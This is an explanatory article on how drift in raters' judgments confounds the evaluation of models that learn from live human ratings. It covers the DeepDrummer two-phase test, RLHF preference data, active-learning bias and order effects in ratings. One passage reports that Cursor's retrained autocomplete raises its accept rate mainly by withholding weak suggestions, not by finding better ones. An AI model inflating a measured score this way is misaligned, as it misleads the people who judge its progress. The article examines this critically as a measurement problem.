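# Testing a model trained on live human ratings when the raters' judgments drift during the session

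## What is measured when a model learns from live ratings?

Some machine-learning systems learn while a person uses them. The model produces an item, such as a drum pattern, a picture or a few lines of code. The person judges it, and the system uses that judgment to update the model before producing more. These judgments are live ratings. They closely resemble the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting chatbots to human preferences. In RLHF, developers collect human judgments, fit a reward model that predicts them, and then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

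When a model learns from live ratings, a rise in those ratings does not by itself show that the model improved, because the listener may judge differently by the end of the session. If a listener liked 20% of the items at the start and 35% at the end, the model may have improved, the listener may have become more lenient, or both.

### The rating loop

In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues call this way of working interactive machine learning. They describe its updates as rapid (made immediately after the user's input), focused (changing one aspect of the model) and incremental (each changing the model only a little). Their most familiar examples are recommender systems for films, music and shopping, which promptly use a user's likes and dislikes to choose the next suggestions.

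The steps are easiest to follow in a small system, the drum-loop generator that Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe in *DeepDrummer* (2020):

1. A generator draws a random pattern of 16 time steps for four drum sounds.
2. A neural network takes in the audio and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that this user will like the loop. The network is a reward model, though the paper calls it a critic. The program alters the pattern bit by bit, favouring alterations that raise the estimate.
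3. The user hears the result, two seconds of drums repeated four times, and clicks "like" or "dislike".
4. The program trains the critic further with the new rating included, and returns to step 1.

Only the critic learns in this system, not the generator, and it starts from random values for every new user. So "the model" means the generator and critic working together.

Commercial training loops are slower and far larger in scale. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and gather the data for the next update.

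The loop runs live because a model learns best from judgments on its own current output, which engineers call "on-policy" data. The training method Jain describes is valid only for suggestions from the version currently being trained, and Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that RLHF developers also prefer judgments on outputs from the current family of models. This complicates measurement because later ratings always concern later versions of the model, so the model's training and the rater's time spent rating increase together.

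### What the rater is asked

A like/dislike rating is a yes-or-no judgment on one item, as when a listener presses thumbs-up on a song. It is quick to give, but each rater decides how good an item must be to earn a like. A thumbs-up can therefore mean different things to different evaluators, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. Its meaning can also change for the same evaluator over time.

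With a numerical scale, people rate how good an item is, as when a hotel guest gives a stay four stars out of five. Unlike a like button, the scale lets them record indifference, but they must decide for themselves what deserves a four.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two items and picks the better one. Chat services sometimes show users two answers in this way. Lambert describes variants that allow ties or record the strength of the preference on a five-point or eight-point scale. He also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

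Scores and pairwise comparisons measure somewhat different things. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, five experts to each category of painting, both by scores from 1 to 5 and by pairwise choice. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. But comparisons alone gave a ranking in arbitrary units, and the researchers needed the scores to tie it to the 1–5 scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found a larger gap with responses from language models. The order implied by people's ratings disagreed with their direct rankings in 58% of comparisons. A gain measured in one format may therefore not appear in the other.

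Some rating formats also don't work for certain material. Alain and colleagues tried pairwise comparison in an early version of their drum program but dropped it because listeners tended to forget the first clip by the time the second ended.

### Why the ratings reveal only a sum

Drift is any systematic change during a session in how a rater would judge the same item. A simple model shows what it does to the evidence. Let p(t) be the probability that the rater likes the item at trial t. Its log-odds is the natural logarithm of p(t) / (1 − p(t)), which is 0 when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above. Then

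log-odds of a like at trial t = q(t) + d(t)

where q(t) is the quality of the model as it stands at trial t, measured by the rater's starting standard, and d(t) is the drift since the start, so that d is 0 at the first trial. Log-odds are convenient because a shift of any size leaves the probability between 0 and 1.

Both q(t) and d(t) change with t, but each trial yields only one rating. If q(t) rises by any amount and d(t) falls by the same amount, the equation predicts the same ratings. Analysis of the learning phase (the part of a session in which ratings train the model) therefore cannot separate the two terms without a further assumption or more data.

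Alain and colleagues warn of a hypothetical case in which a system learns nothing, yet its users like 20% of the loops at the beginning and 35% at the end. In log-odds, this is a rise from −1.39 to −0.62, so a drift of about 0.77 in the users' judgments would account for all of it. Other combinations of learning and drift could produce the same rise.

| What happened | Change in q | Change in d | Like rate in the session | Final model's like rate at the starting standard |
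|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model improved, rater steady | +0.77 | 0 | 20% → 35% | 35% |
| Model learned nothing, rater grew lenient | 0 | +0.77 | 20% → 35% | 20% |
| Model improved a great deal, rater grew stricter | +1.39 | −0.62 | 20% → 35% | 50% |
| Model improved, rater grew stricter by as much | +0.77 | −0.77 | 20% → 20% | 35% |

The last row shows the opposite case from the system that learns nothing. The model has improved but its learning curve is flat, so an experimenter who trusted the curve would discard the model.

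Some evidence suggests that people grow stricter as a learner gets better. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group, and in the third round every group saw the same passable route. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the mean rating was +9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen a passable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. Only the "bad" group differed reliably from the others.

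It is uncertain how far this applies to ratings of taste, because the researchers had told participants beforehand how good their dog was, and someone who is teaching may praise a mediocre step as encouragement. But Alain and colleagues noticed something similar with their like button. New users naturally want to rate clips against each other, and may press "like" for a mediocre clip because it is better than what they have heard so far.

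Raters can also shift their standards towards what the model can do. Amershi and colleagues report that students training gesture-controlled musical instruments sometimes adjusted their goals to match what the model could do. That would raise the ratings without any further improvement in the instrument. Practice and fatigue can also change the ratings.

Collecting more ratings does not show whether a rise in likes comes from the model learning or the raters' judgments drifting. Suppose one person gives 80 ratings and likes 8 of the first 40 items and 14 of the last 40. The rise from 20% to 35% is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 25 such people, the same rise is more than seven standard errors, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but drift is as plausible as it was with one person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction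 for RLHF in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Averaging over many labels weakens the effect of raters' states if they fluctuate independently around a stable preference, but does not remove it if they shift persistently in one direction. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and does not establish that such shifts occur in real preference data.

The equation also simplifies drift by assuming that it moves the log-odds of every item by the same amount. This describes a criterion shift, in which the rater becomes more or less strict but would still rank the items in the same order. A change in taste, however, alters the ranking. For instance, a listener may come to prefer sparse rhythms to busy ones. A model that makes sparse rhythms would then have one quality by the listener's taste at the start of the session and another by their taste at the end,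 so a single q(t) could no longer describe it.

Comparisons cancel out a criterion shift. If a person judges items A and B at the same moment, the log-odds of choosing A is (q_A + d) − (q_B + d) = q_A − q_B, so the shift d drops out. Goldberger and Rudi point out that moving all items up or down together leaves their order unchanged, so comparisons carry no information about the average level. When both items come from the current model, even a thousand comparisons will not show whether that model is better than the one from an hour ago. Comparisons also do not cancel out a taste change, because it moves A and B by different amounts.

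### Items chosen for what they teach

The learning curve would be suspect even with a perfectly steady rater, because the rated items are not a fair sample of what the model would normally produce. In active learning, the system chooses which items to ask the person about so that it can learn from fewer ratings, and the useful items are often ones on which the model is unsure or mistaken.

If a system always asks about the item whose estimated chance of a like is closest to 50%, and its estimates are reasonably accurate, the rater will like about half the items throughout the session, however much the model has learned. The drum program instead favours loops that its critic scores highly. Alain and colleagues observe that even then, most of the learning comes from loops that the critic confidently but wrongly predicts the user will like.

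Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, consider a system that picks M items for labelling from a pool of N. Because the system does not pick them at random, the average prediction error on those items is a biased estimate of the error on the population. The researchers distinguish this from overfitting bias, which arises because a model has already adapted to the items it trained on. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the two biases usually have opposite effects: selecting difficult items makes the measured error too high, and overfitting makes it too low. They may partly offset each other, but they do not necessarily cancel.

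Farquhar and colleagues correct the selection bias with weights. If the system picked the m-th item with probability π, the error on that item gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)π) − 1)

If the system picks items purely at random, every weight is 1. If it will pick 10 items from a pool of 100, and it picked the first with probability 5% instead of 1%, that item gets a weight of about 0.27. The correction is complete only if every item in the pool had some chance of being picked, and the experimenter must know that chance. The correction is also meant for evaluating one fixed model, but in a live loop the model changes between ratings. Reweighting items also does not correct for drift in the raters' judgments.

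A model can also look better than it is by being selective about when it makes suggestions. Jain reports that Cursor's retrained autocomplete model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. In a simplified version of the training reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and making no suggestion earns 0, so the model maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. On an equal number of requests, these figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers may well welcome fewer interruptions, but the higher accept rate seems to come much more from withholding weak suggestions than from finding additional good ones.

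Outside the laboratory, users also choose what to rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on conversational models in a live product, reports that people often don't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but tend to give one at the end of a conversation, where thanks and pleasantries are common. The share of positive ratings also varied significantly with the type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A shift in what people use the product for could therefore change this share even if the model and every user's standards stayed the same.

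### Three meanings of "it improved"

The narrowest claim is that the final model is better than the initial one for this rater, or in the notation above, that q is higher at the end than at the start. Showing this requires the rater to judge both models under the same d, which never happens during the learning phase. To meet this requirement, Alain and colleagues had listeners rate new loops from both models after training had stopped. No outside test can show whether someone likes a drum loop, but where a task has an outside standard, developers can rely less on the rater. Cursor runs each new version of its coding model Composer on separate test suites before release, to catch versions that have become worse in ways the live feedback missed.

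A stronger claim is that the model learned this rater's taste rather than what most people like. The two are easy to confuse in the drum program, because its designers deliberately included a few unpleasant sounds in the library. A critic that learned to avoid those sounds would please nearly everyone, so it would beat the untrained critic for each user without learning anything about that user's own taste. Personal taste is also harder to learn from a short session, since 80 like/dislike ratings carry at most 80 bits of information. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) tested how well a reward model adapts to 500 users absent from its training, each with preferences built from a combination of 13 features. The model performed worse with very few examples from a user. The paper attributes this to the problem itself, since many combinations of features can explain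 the same few choices.

The claim that the gain lasts beyond the session needs separate evidence. The rater's taste may have changed by the next day, and if the model keeps learning, later updates may undo earlier ones. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied the second risk in small language models that carried out tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted up to a year and used simulated users and fixed test tasks that never entered training. Models that judged their own work improved and then declined. The most careful judge learned only from clear verdicts in the users' reactions. For two weeks, it kept four of five runs close to the level of models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 those runs had fallen to the level of the models that judged themselves, although few failed attempts had entered their training.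 An evaluation at the end of the second week would have missed this decline, which a change in taste cannot explain because the test tasks were fixed.

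## How does an experiment separate learning from evaluation?

Experimenters usually stop training partway through the session. In the evaluation phase that follows, they use the ratings only to compare the models. The rater can then judge the untrained and trained models at the same stage of the session.

Alain and colleagues tested their drum-loop generator in this way because ten minutes of rating drum loops might change how a listener behaves. They cite *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014), which describes how a person's idea of a category can change while they label examples, making the labels inconsistent. For instance, someone sorting e-mail may treat newsletters as spam at first and later decide they are harmless.

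### The two phases of the drum-loop test

In the learning phase, which the paper calls Phase I, each listener rated 80 loops with "like" or "dislike", and the program retrained that listener's critic with every rating. The program drew loops with a probability proportional to the critic's current score, so a loop scoring 0.8 was four times as likely to appear as one scoring 0.2. The mix of loops therefore changed as the critic learned. Alain and colleagues excluded these ratings, 2,000 of the study's 3,500, from their analysis.

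The program then froze two versions of the critic, the initial one with its random starting values and the final one trained on all 80 ratings. For the evaluation phase (Phase II), it generated 30 new loops with each. The listener rated these 60 loops in random order, using the same two buttons, without being told which critic had selected each one.

Each of these choices prevents a different mistake. If the final critic had kept learning during Phase II, its first and last loops would have come from different models, and the average over 30 loops would not have described either model.

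In Phase II, the same experienced listener judges both critics, so the drift d cancels out, as it does when a rater compares two items side by side. Returning to the initial critic requires 30 extra ratings per person. Using the first ratings of Phase I as the "before" measurement would avoid these, but they came from a listener who had heard hardly any loops.

That requires d to be the same for both sets of loops, but listeners' judgments may keep drifting during Phase II. If listeners had heard all the initial critic's loops before the final critic's, any fatigue would have lowered mainly the final critic's ratings. Shuffling the loops gives both sets the same drift on average.

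Not telling listeners which model made each loop is an example of blinding. A listener who has just spent ten minutes training a model may hope the effort was worthwhile, and might favour its loops if the screen identified them.

The Phase II loops had to be new because, as Alain and colleagues point out, listeners might have recognized loops from Phase I. Old loops would also have given the final critic an unfair advantage, since it had trained on this listener's ratings of them. The system can easily make new loops because 16 time steps for each of four sounds allow more than 10^19 patterns, even before the program picks the four sounds from its library of 340. Phase II is therefore a held-out comparison on new loops whose ratings never enter training.

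### Results for 25 listeners

On average, the 25 listeners liked 37% of the initial critic's loops and about 54% of the final critic's, a rise of about 0.69 in log-odds. The hypothetical drift from 20% to 35% discussed earlier was a rise of 0.77, so a moderate change in the listeners' judgments could have produced an equally large rise in the Phase I learning curve. It could not have produced the difference in Phase II in the same way.

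Alain and colleagues checked the result with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each of the 25 people, they subtracted the like rate for the initial critic from the like rate for the final one. The test ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The p-value was 0.00013, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the group's result.

Results varied widely between listeners. The difference was positive for 18 of them (72%) and around 0.2 or more for nine (36%). The two published versions of the paper differ on whether those nine reached 0.2 or exceeded it, which matters a little because a listener's difference could be exactly 0.2, or six loops out of 30.

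The paper does not say how uncertain a single listener's result is, but its figures allow a rough calculation. If each rating is an independent draw, the standard error of one person's difference is

√(0.37 × 0.63/30 + 0.54 × 0.46/30) ≈ 0.13

or about four loops out of 30. A 95% interval for one listener therefore extends about 0.25 in each direction, which is wider than the average gain of 0.17. If the critic had learned nothing at all, roughly 5 to 8% of listeners would still have reached a difference of 0.2 by chance.

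The same arithmetic gives the number of listeners expected in each group if nobody had truly gained, and if everyone had truly gained 17 percentage points. Only the last row comes from the paper.

| | Listeners with a positive difference | Listeners with a difference of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody gained | about 11 of 25 | 1 or 2 of 25 |
| Expected if everyone gained 17 points | about 22 of 25 | about 11 of 25 |
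| Observed | 18 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Chance does not explain the gains of the nine people at the top. But seven people showed no gain, and we would expect only about three if everyone's true gain were equal, so the critic probably learned more about some listeners than about others. A listener with an observed difference of zero could easily have a true gain of 10 or 15 points, so Alain and colleagues overstate what is known about any particular person when they say that the people clustered around zero saw no improvement. Halving the error for one person would take 240 ratings instead of 60, or about 40 minutes at the study's pace, and fatigue would then be a greater concern.

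The group average is much more precise. Its standard error from this kind of noise is about 0.13/√25, or 0.025, and the gain of 0.17 is nearly seven times as large. This standard error applies to these 25 people. An estimate for listeners in general would also have to allow for differences between people.

### What the drum-loop test leaves open

The experimenter compared the final critic with a baseline critic that had random values. To beat this baseline, the final critic only had to learn something from 80 ratings. It might still do worse than a critic trained on other people's ratings, or than a short description of the user's taste. Some later studies include stronger baselines of this kind. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), for example, includes one that worked from a preference profile users had written themselves.

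The weak baseline matters more because the designers put a few unpleasant sounds in the library. If the initial critic's loops used all 340 sounds equally often, about 11% of them would contain at least one of ten especially bad sounds. If nobody ever liked those loops, a critic that learned only to avoid the ten sounds would raise the like rate from 37% to about 42%. With 30 such sounds, the rate would rise to 54%, which would account for the whole measured gain. The designers added only a few, so avoiding them probably explains part of the improvement, though the library may well contain other sounds that most people dislike.

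A more direct check would be to let people rate loops selected by someone else's critic. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) did something similar with images. Images tuned to the person judging them had the highest preference score (1065), but images tuned to other people scored nearly as high (1038).

The way the program selected loops for Phase II also limits the results. Alain and colleagues wanted to present the very best loops that each critic could find, so the program used only those that the critic scored at 0.95 or higher. The results are therefore little guide to what a user would hear under the looser sampling of Phase I, where weaker loops also appeared. The 37% like rate is for patterns that a network with random values happened to score highly, not for random drum patterns. Testing another 30 loops, drawn at random without any critic, would have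 shown whether the initial critic was a neutral starting point.

The filter also shows how overconfident the trained critic was. If its scores had been accurate, listeners would have liked at least 95% of its loops in Phase II, but they liked about 54%. This gap is not very surprising, because a program that searches a huge number of patterns for the highest scores finds the ones the critic overrates along with the good ones. The critic was still useful as a filter, but its scores would have been a very poor measure of progress.

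The listeners who judged both critics had just been through Phase I. If those ten minutes gave them a taste for the kind of loop that the final critic rates highly, that critic would score better in Phase II even if it had not matched the taste they arrived with. Shuffling cannot remove this effect, because the effect favours one set of loops over the other. Testing earlier was not possible, since the final critic does not exist until Phase I is over. The experimenters could have played the same 60 loops to the same people a few days later, when the immediate effects of the session might have faded. The study had no such retest, so we also don't know whether the listeners would still have preferred the final critic's loops the next day.

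### Single clips or pairs

Phase II could have presented loops in pairs, one from each critic. Alain and colleagues had dropped pairwise comparison because listeners tended to forget the first clip, but they acknowledge that they have no quantitative data to support such interface choices.

Other audio researchers do use pairs. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) describes comparing pairs as common practice and reports preferences on 2,520 pairs of generated clips. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), participants chose between 10-second clips, slightly longer than the eight seconds of a repeated drum loop, so clip length does not explain the disagreement. The number of judgments may be part of the reason. Each participant in the benchmarking study answered only three questions about which music they preferred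 and three about how well it matched a text, whereas the drum-loop listeners gave 140 ratings.

A rough calculation suggests that having listeners choose between paired loops would have been more informative than having them rate loops separately, provided that they remembered both loops. If the final critic is better by 0.69 in log-odds, a listener with a perfect memory should choose its loop in about 67% of pairs. Over 30 pairs, that is about 1.8 standard errors from an even split. With the same number of loops heard, the 60 separate ratings that Alain and colleagues collected put a typical listener's gain at only 1.3 standard errors. If forgetting turned about a quarter of the paired choices into guesses, the advantage would disappear.

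Letting raters replay what they are judging is one remedy for forgetting. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) let people compare pairs of game controller vibrations and replay both as often as they liked. Forty comparisons took a little under 13 minutes on average.

### Later systems with and without an evaluation phase

Some recent work still relies on ratings from the learning phase to evaluate the model. In *Music Generation using Human-In-The-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Justus (2025) describes a program that alters a short melody and its percussion step by step, while a user rates each version from 1 to 10. Thirteen people tested it, and their ratings rose over the training episodes, which Justus takes as evidence of "improved composition quality". But there was no frozen model for comparison, so the rise could equally have come from users growing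 used to the program's style. Justus also collected separate ratings of musicality, novelty and coherence, which the program did not use as rewards, but he reports only their distribution and gives no ratings of an untrained program for comparison.

The stopping rule in *Fly Away* (2025) carries a related risk. Participants took simulated air-taxi flights of 30 seconds and rated each one, and an optimizer used the ratings to adjust the display for the next flight, up to 30 times. If someone gave a display the best possible ratings on every measure, the session ended and the researchers treated that display as the person's optimum. A rater who becomes more lenient is more likely to trigger this rule, whatever display is on screen. The study was mainly meant to compare flights with and without a moving chair, not to prove that the optimizer worked. But anyone who wants to use the resulting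 displays would need to know whether people still prefer them in a new comparison.

Zhang and colleagues separated learning from evaluation. After the 40 learning comparisons, each of their 13 participants made four validation choices, and the model predicted 92.3% of these correctly (48 of 52). The test was fairly easy, however. One pair compared the model's highest-ranked signal with its lowest-ranked, and two compared the highest-ranked signal with a middling one, the second time with the positions swapped. The fourth pair was two very different signals with a large predicted difference. A model based only on which vibrations people generally dislike might also have done well, but the study did not include one.

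The researchers had participants compare pairs instead of giving scores because they were concerned about drift and fatigue, but their model still assumes a person's taste stays stable throughout the session. Four choices made immediately afterwards cannot test that assumption. In a further check, participants tuned their favourite vibrations by hand, and the learned model ranked these above about 81% of all possible signals on average. This check is more informative because the participants produced the signals, not the model.

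In a much larger study, the evaluation phase also measured progress during learning. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that uses a few pairwise choices to pick the most suitable answer for a user from a fixed pool. Each of the 960 participants considered a single question, such as what to cook for dinner. After the learning comparisons, they judged three candidates against a standard answer that the language model had produced without any feedback. The candidates were the system's final pick, its pick halfway through, and a random answer from the pool. Participants did not know which method they were using.

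Among people who followed their own taste in food, the halfway pick beat the standard answer 79.2% of the time and the final pick 85.8%, compared with 43.8% for the random answer. For images, the figures were 79.8%, 82.4% and 42.3%. Participants judged the halfway and final picks at the same stage, so drift during the learning comparisons cannot by itself explain the rise from one to the other. The rise is modest given standard errors of three to four points on each figure, and most of the benefit had appeared by the halfway point. Each person made only three evaluation judgments, which is too few to draw conclusions about individuals rather than groups.

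The fixed pool creates a problem that the drum-loop test avoided. In each learning comparison, Pădurean and colleagues' system shows the answer it currently ranks highest beside another answer. By the end, many participants had probably already seen and chosen the final pick, whereas the standard answer was new to them. Some may have recognized their earlier choice and repeated it. This matters less if the aim is just to find a good answer in that pool, but the test cannot show that the system learned preferences that carry over to new answers.

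*Accessibility Scout* (2025) comes closer to the drum-loop design. Its system looks for obstacles in photographs of buildings, based on a description of the user's abilities. Participants first trained their own user model for an hour. The researchers then ran the system twice on 15 remaining images, once with the trained user model and once with an empty one, and shuffled the results for a blind test. This baseline is stronger than a random network because the underlying language model already contains a good deal of information about accessibility. But the researchers drew the test items from concerns that only one of the two versions had raised. Like the 0.95 filter, this limits the test to a selected part of the output.

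*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) compared separate groups of people. All participants first rated the helpfulness of several statistical models that display their workings as curves. One group then worked with a version matched to its ratings, while a control group received a random version. Because both groups had done the same kind of rating, the practice alone should not favour either. However, each person judged only one assigned version at the end, so differences between strict and lenient people add noise. The drum-loop test removes this noise by having everyone rate both critics.

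A separate evaluation phase also helps less if raters receive other information about the models. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) compared two systems that help a user choose a language model. Participants used both, under the neutral labels A and B, and then rated the final model each had selected. Before rating them, participants saw each system's spending, its number of rounds and details of the model it selected. They could therefore prefer the cheaper system, or a model with an impressive description, even if its answers were no better.

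## How do earlier items change the next rating?

Part of the drift d(t) depends on which items the rater has just judged. A listener may rate a mediocre loop generously because they liked the one before it, or harshly because the one before it was much better. These influences are called order effects, and psychologists have found them in judgments of loudness, sweetness, prices, faces and essays.

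Two effects of earlier items pull the next rating in opposite directions. Assimilation moves a rating towards the previous rating, while contrast moves it away from the quality of the previous item. Both can happen on the same trial, because assimilation depends on the rater's previous answer and contrast on what the rater saw or heard.

### The last rating and the last item

Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, separated the two effects with photographs of faces. Twenty-five women rated the attractiveness of 80 male faces from 1 to 8. Each face appeared twice, in random order, which made 160 trials. Beforehand, 26 other people had rated the same faces, and their average rating served as a face's value. For each participant, the researchers fitted the equation

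rating = constant + a × value of this face + b × previous rating + c × value of previous face

On average, a was 1.09, b was 0.21 and c was −0.23. If a rater gave one face a 5 and another face of the same value a 6, the next face would get 0.21 points more after the 6, which is the effect b measures. The effect c measures appears when a rater gives two faces the same rating, although other people found one of them a full point more attractive. The next face would then get 0.23 points less after the more attractive one. The estimate of b was positive for 24 of the 25 women and that of c was negative for all of them, although most of the individual estimates of c were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also found both effects when people rated how agreeable ringtones sounded.

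In a typical case, the two effects roughly cancel. If the previous face was one point more attractive, it usually received a rating about 1.09 points higher, which would raise the next rating by 0.21 × 1.09, or 0.23 points. Contrast then lowers the next rating by 0.23 points. The effects also nearly cancel during slow improvement. If every face became one point more attractive over a session, the equation implies that ratings would end up 1.10 points higher instead of 1.09. If drum loops behaved like these faces, the influence of the last trial would hardly change a learning curve, but it would still distort the individual ratings that the model trains on.

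A positive b does not prove that the previous rating pulled the next one. Someone who feels generous for ten faces in a row will give ten high ratings, which will look like assimilation in the equation. But some of Huang and colleagues' other experiments are hard to explain by mood. Assimilation was weaker when participants spoke their ratings aloud instead of pressing a key, which suggests that part of it is a tendency to repeat the same movement. When participants learned the previous item's value after rating it, contrast disappeared but assimilation only weakened. When faces and ringtones alternated, ratings still moved towards the one just given, but contrast with the previous item disappeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that contrast arises in perception, while assimilation comes from using the last answer as a starting point.

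An experiment by Pegors and others (2015) separated the effect of the previous answer from the effect of the previous face. Participants alternately rated how dark a person's hair was and how attractive a face was, so the answer before each attractiveness rating was not about attractiveness. The attractiveness ratings still moved towards the previous hair rating, and away from the attractiveness of the previous face.

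In *Sequential effects in preference decision*, Chang, Kim and Cho (2017) asked 16 students how much they liked artistic photographs, on a scale from −3 to 3. They asked about liking because people might judge attractiveness partly by a shared standard of beauty. Each student rated the same 30 neutral photographs twice, once after a picture that other people had liked and once after one that they had disliked. The neutral photographs scored 0.14 standard deviations higher after a liked picture. A generous mood cannot explain the difference, because the experimenters chose which picture came first. The design does not separate the effect of the previous answer from that of the previous picture, so 0.14 is the net effect of assimilation minus any contrast. None of the students guessed what the experiment was about.

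Neither method transfers easily to a live session. A learning system chooses each item based on earlier ratings, including the last one, whereas the next item in these experiments did not depend on the last rating. If a listener likes a loop and then likes the similar one the program plays next, the program may have learned something, or the second like may be assimilation. The regression also needs a value for each item that does not come from the rater. Huang and colleagues used the average of other people's ratings, which is the wrong measure when a model is learning one person's taste.

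### Examination essays and Olympic dives

Professional raters with a marking scheme also show order effects. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance examination. The raters received the essays in random order, and at least two of them scored each essay on a 20-point scale. For every score, the researchers counted how many of the rater's previous nine scores had been high (16 or above). They adjusted for the student's ability, using the student's other English marks, and for raters who were always strict or lenient.

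An essay that followed nine high scores received 1.79 points more than one that followed none, but a run of nine high scores occurred in only 0.2% of cases. In a more common comparison, an essay that followed four high scores received 0.59 points more than an essay that followed one, or about 13% of a standard deviation. The effect of nine high scores ranged from 0.06 points for one rater to 4.52 for another, and it was smaller for raters with more experience.

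The essay study measures only the net effect of earlier scores on the next one. It has no separate term for the quality of the earlier essays, so it cannot show whether there was also a weaker contrast effect. The analysis accounts only for leniency that lasts throughout the marking, so it cannot distinguish a rater who was lenient for one afternoon from one whose earlier scores drew later ones toward them.

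Olympic diving seems to show the reverse. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) analyzes 3,872 scores from the eight finals of the 2012 and 2016 Games. Eight pairs of divers competed in each final, and 11 judges scored every dive. Kramer correlated each judge's score with the same judge's score for the previous dive. Across whole events the correlations were positive, but this was misleading. Divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and get lower scores for them, so high scores occur near other high scores even if judges are not influenced by their earlier scores. An experimenter who looks for assimilation in a learning phase faces the same problem, because high ratings also occur near each other when a model improves.

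Within single rounds, the correlations were between −0.19 and −0.36 in six finals and zero in the other two. Kramer interprets this as a contrast effect, in which a pair scored worse after a strong dive and better after a weak one.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. In a random sequence of only eight scores, a high score leaves mostly lower ones to come next, so the correlation between neighbours is about −1/7, or −0.14, even if the previous dive has no effect on the judges. The average over the eight finals was −0.21. The organisers drew the diving order only once per final, so if a weak pair happened to dive after a strong one, it did so in every round. With only eight draws, chance could easily produce the gap between −0.14 and −0.21. Kramer had no measure of the dives' quality apart from the judges' scores, so he could not check whether the dives that followed strong ones really were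 worse.

### The range of items a rater has in mind

Raters also carry a sense of the whole set of items they have met. The psychologist Allen Parducci described how this sets their scale in range-frequency theory, which he developed in the 1960s. According to the theory, a person judges an item partly by where it lies between the worst and best items they have in mind (the range value) and partly by how many of those items it beats (the frequency value):

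J = w × (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

Here S is the quality of the item, rank is its place counted from the worst, and N is the number of items the person has in mind, including this one. The weight w sets how much the range counts. J runs from 0 to 1, and the person converts it to whatever scale the experimenter provides.

Suppose an item has a quality of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is 0.5. One rater has just heard ten mostly poor items, with qualities of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45, plus one of 60. Another has just heard ten mostly good items, with qualities of 40, 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 95. Both rate items from 1 to 10.

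| Items in mind | Range value | Frequency value | Rating of the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten poor items | 0.82 | 0.90 | 8.7 |
| Ten good items | 0.18 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| Ten poor items, plus a remembered 0 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 7.0 |
| Ten good items, plus a remembered 0 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 4.0 |

The first two rows overstate the effect because they assume that raters have never heard a drum before the session. In the last two rows, each rater remembers one terrible and one excellent example, and the gap shrinks from 6.4 points to 3. An experimenter can therefore reduce the effect by playing very bad and very good examples before the session starts. This doesn't remove it entirely, because the frequency value still depends on what the rater hears during the session.

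Suppose a model improves steadily for 40 trials and then stops improving. At trial 40, a typical item beats nearly everything the rater has heard, so its frequency value is close to 1. By trial 80, the rater has heard about 40 more items of the same standard. A typical item still beats the 40 early ones but only half of the later ones, so its frequency value has fallen to about 0.75. The model's ratings have gone down even though it is as good as it was at trial 40. While the model was improving, the frequency value was close to 1 whether it improved quickly or slowly, so that part of the rating is almost no use for measuring how fast the model learned.

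The strength of this effect in practice depends on which items raters remember, which the formula does not specify. If they remember only the last ten or so, ratings will fall soon after progress stops.

A yes-or-no judgment can shift in a similar way. Levari et al. (2018) asked people whether dots were blue. When blue dots became rarer, participants began to count as blue some dots they had earlier rejected. By analogy, as a learning system stops producing bad loops, listeners may start to dislike loops they would have accepted in the first minute. Judging a dot's colour is simpler than judging music, so the size of the shift may be very different.

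Earlier items also affect ratings in an evaluation phase. The drum-loop test shuffled the two critics' loops together, so the final critic's loops probably benefited from the weaker ones around them. A listener who heard only the final critic's loops might well have liked fewer of them.

### Grading a learner against its own past

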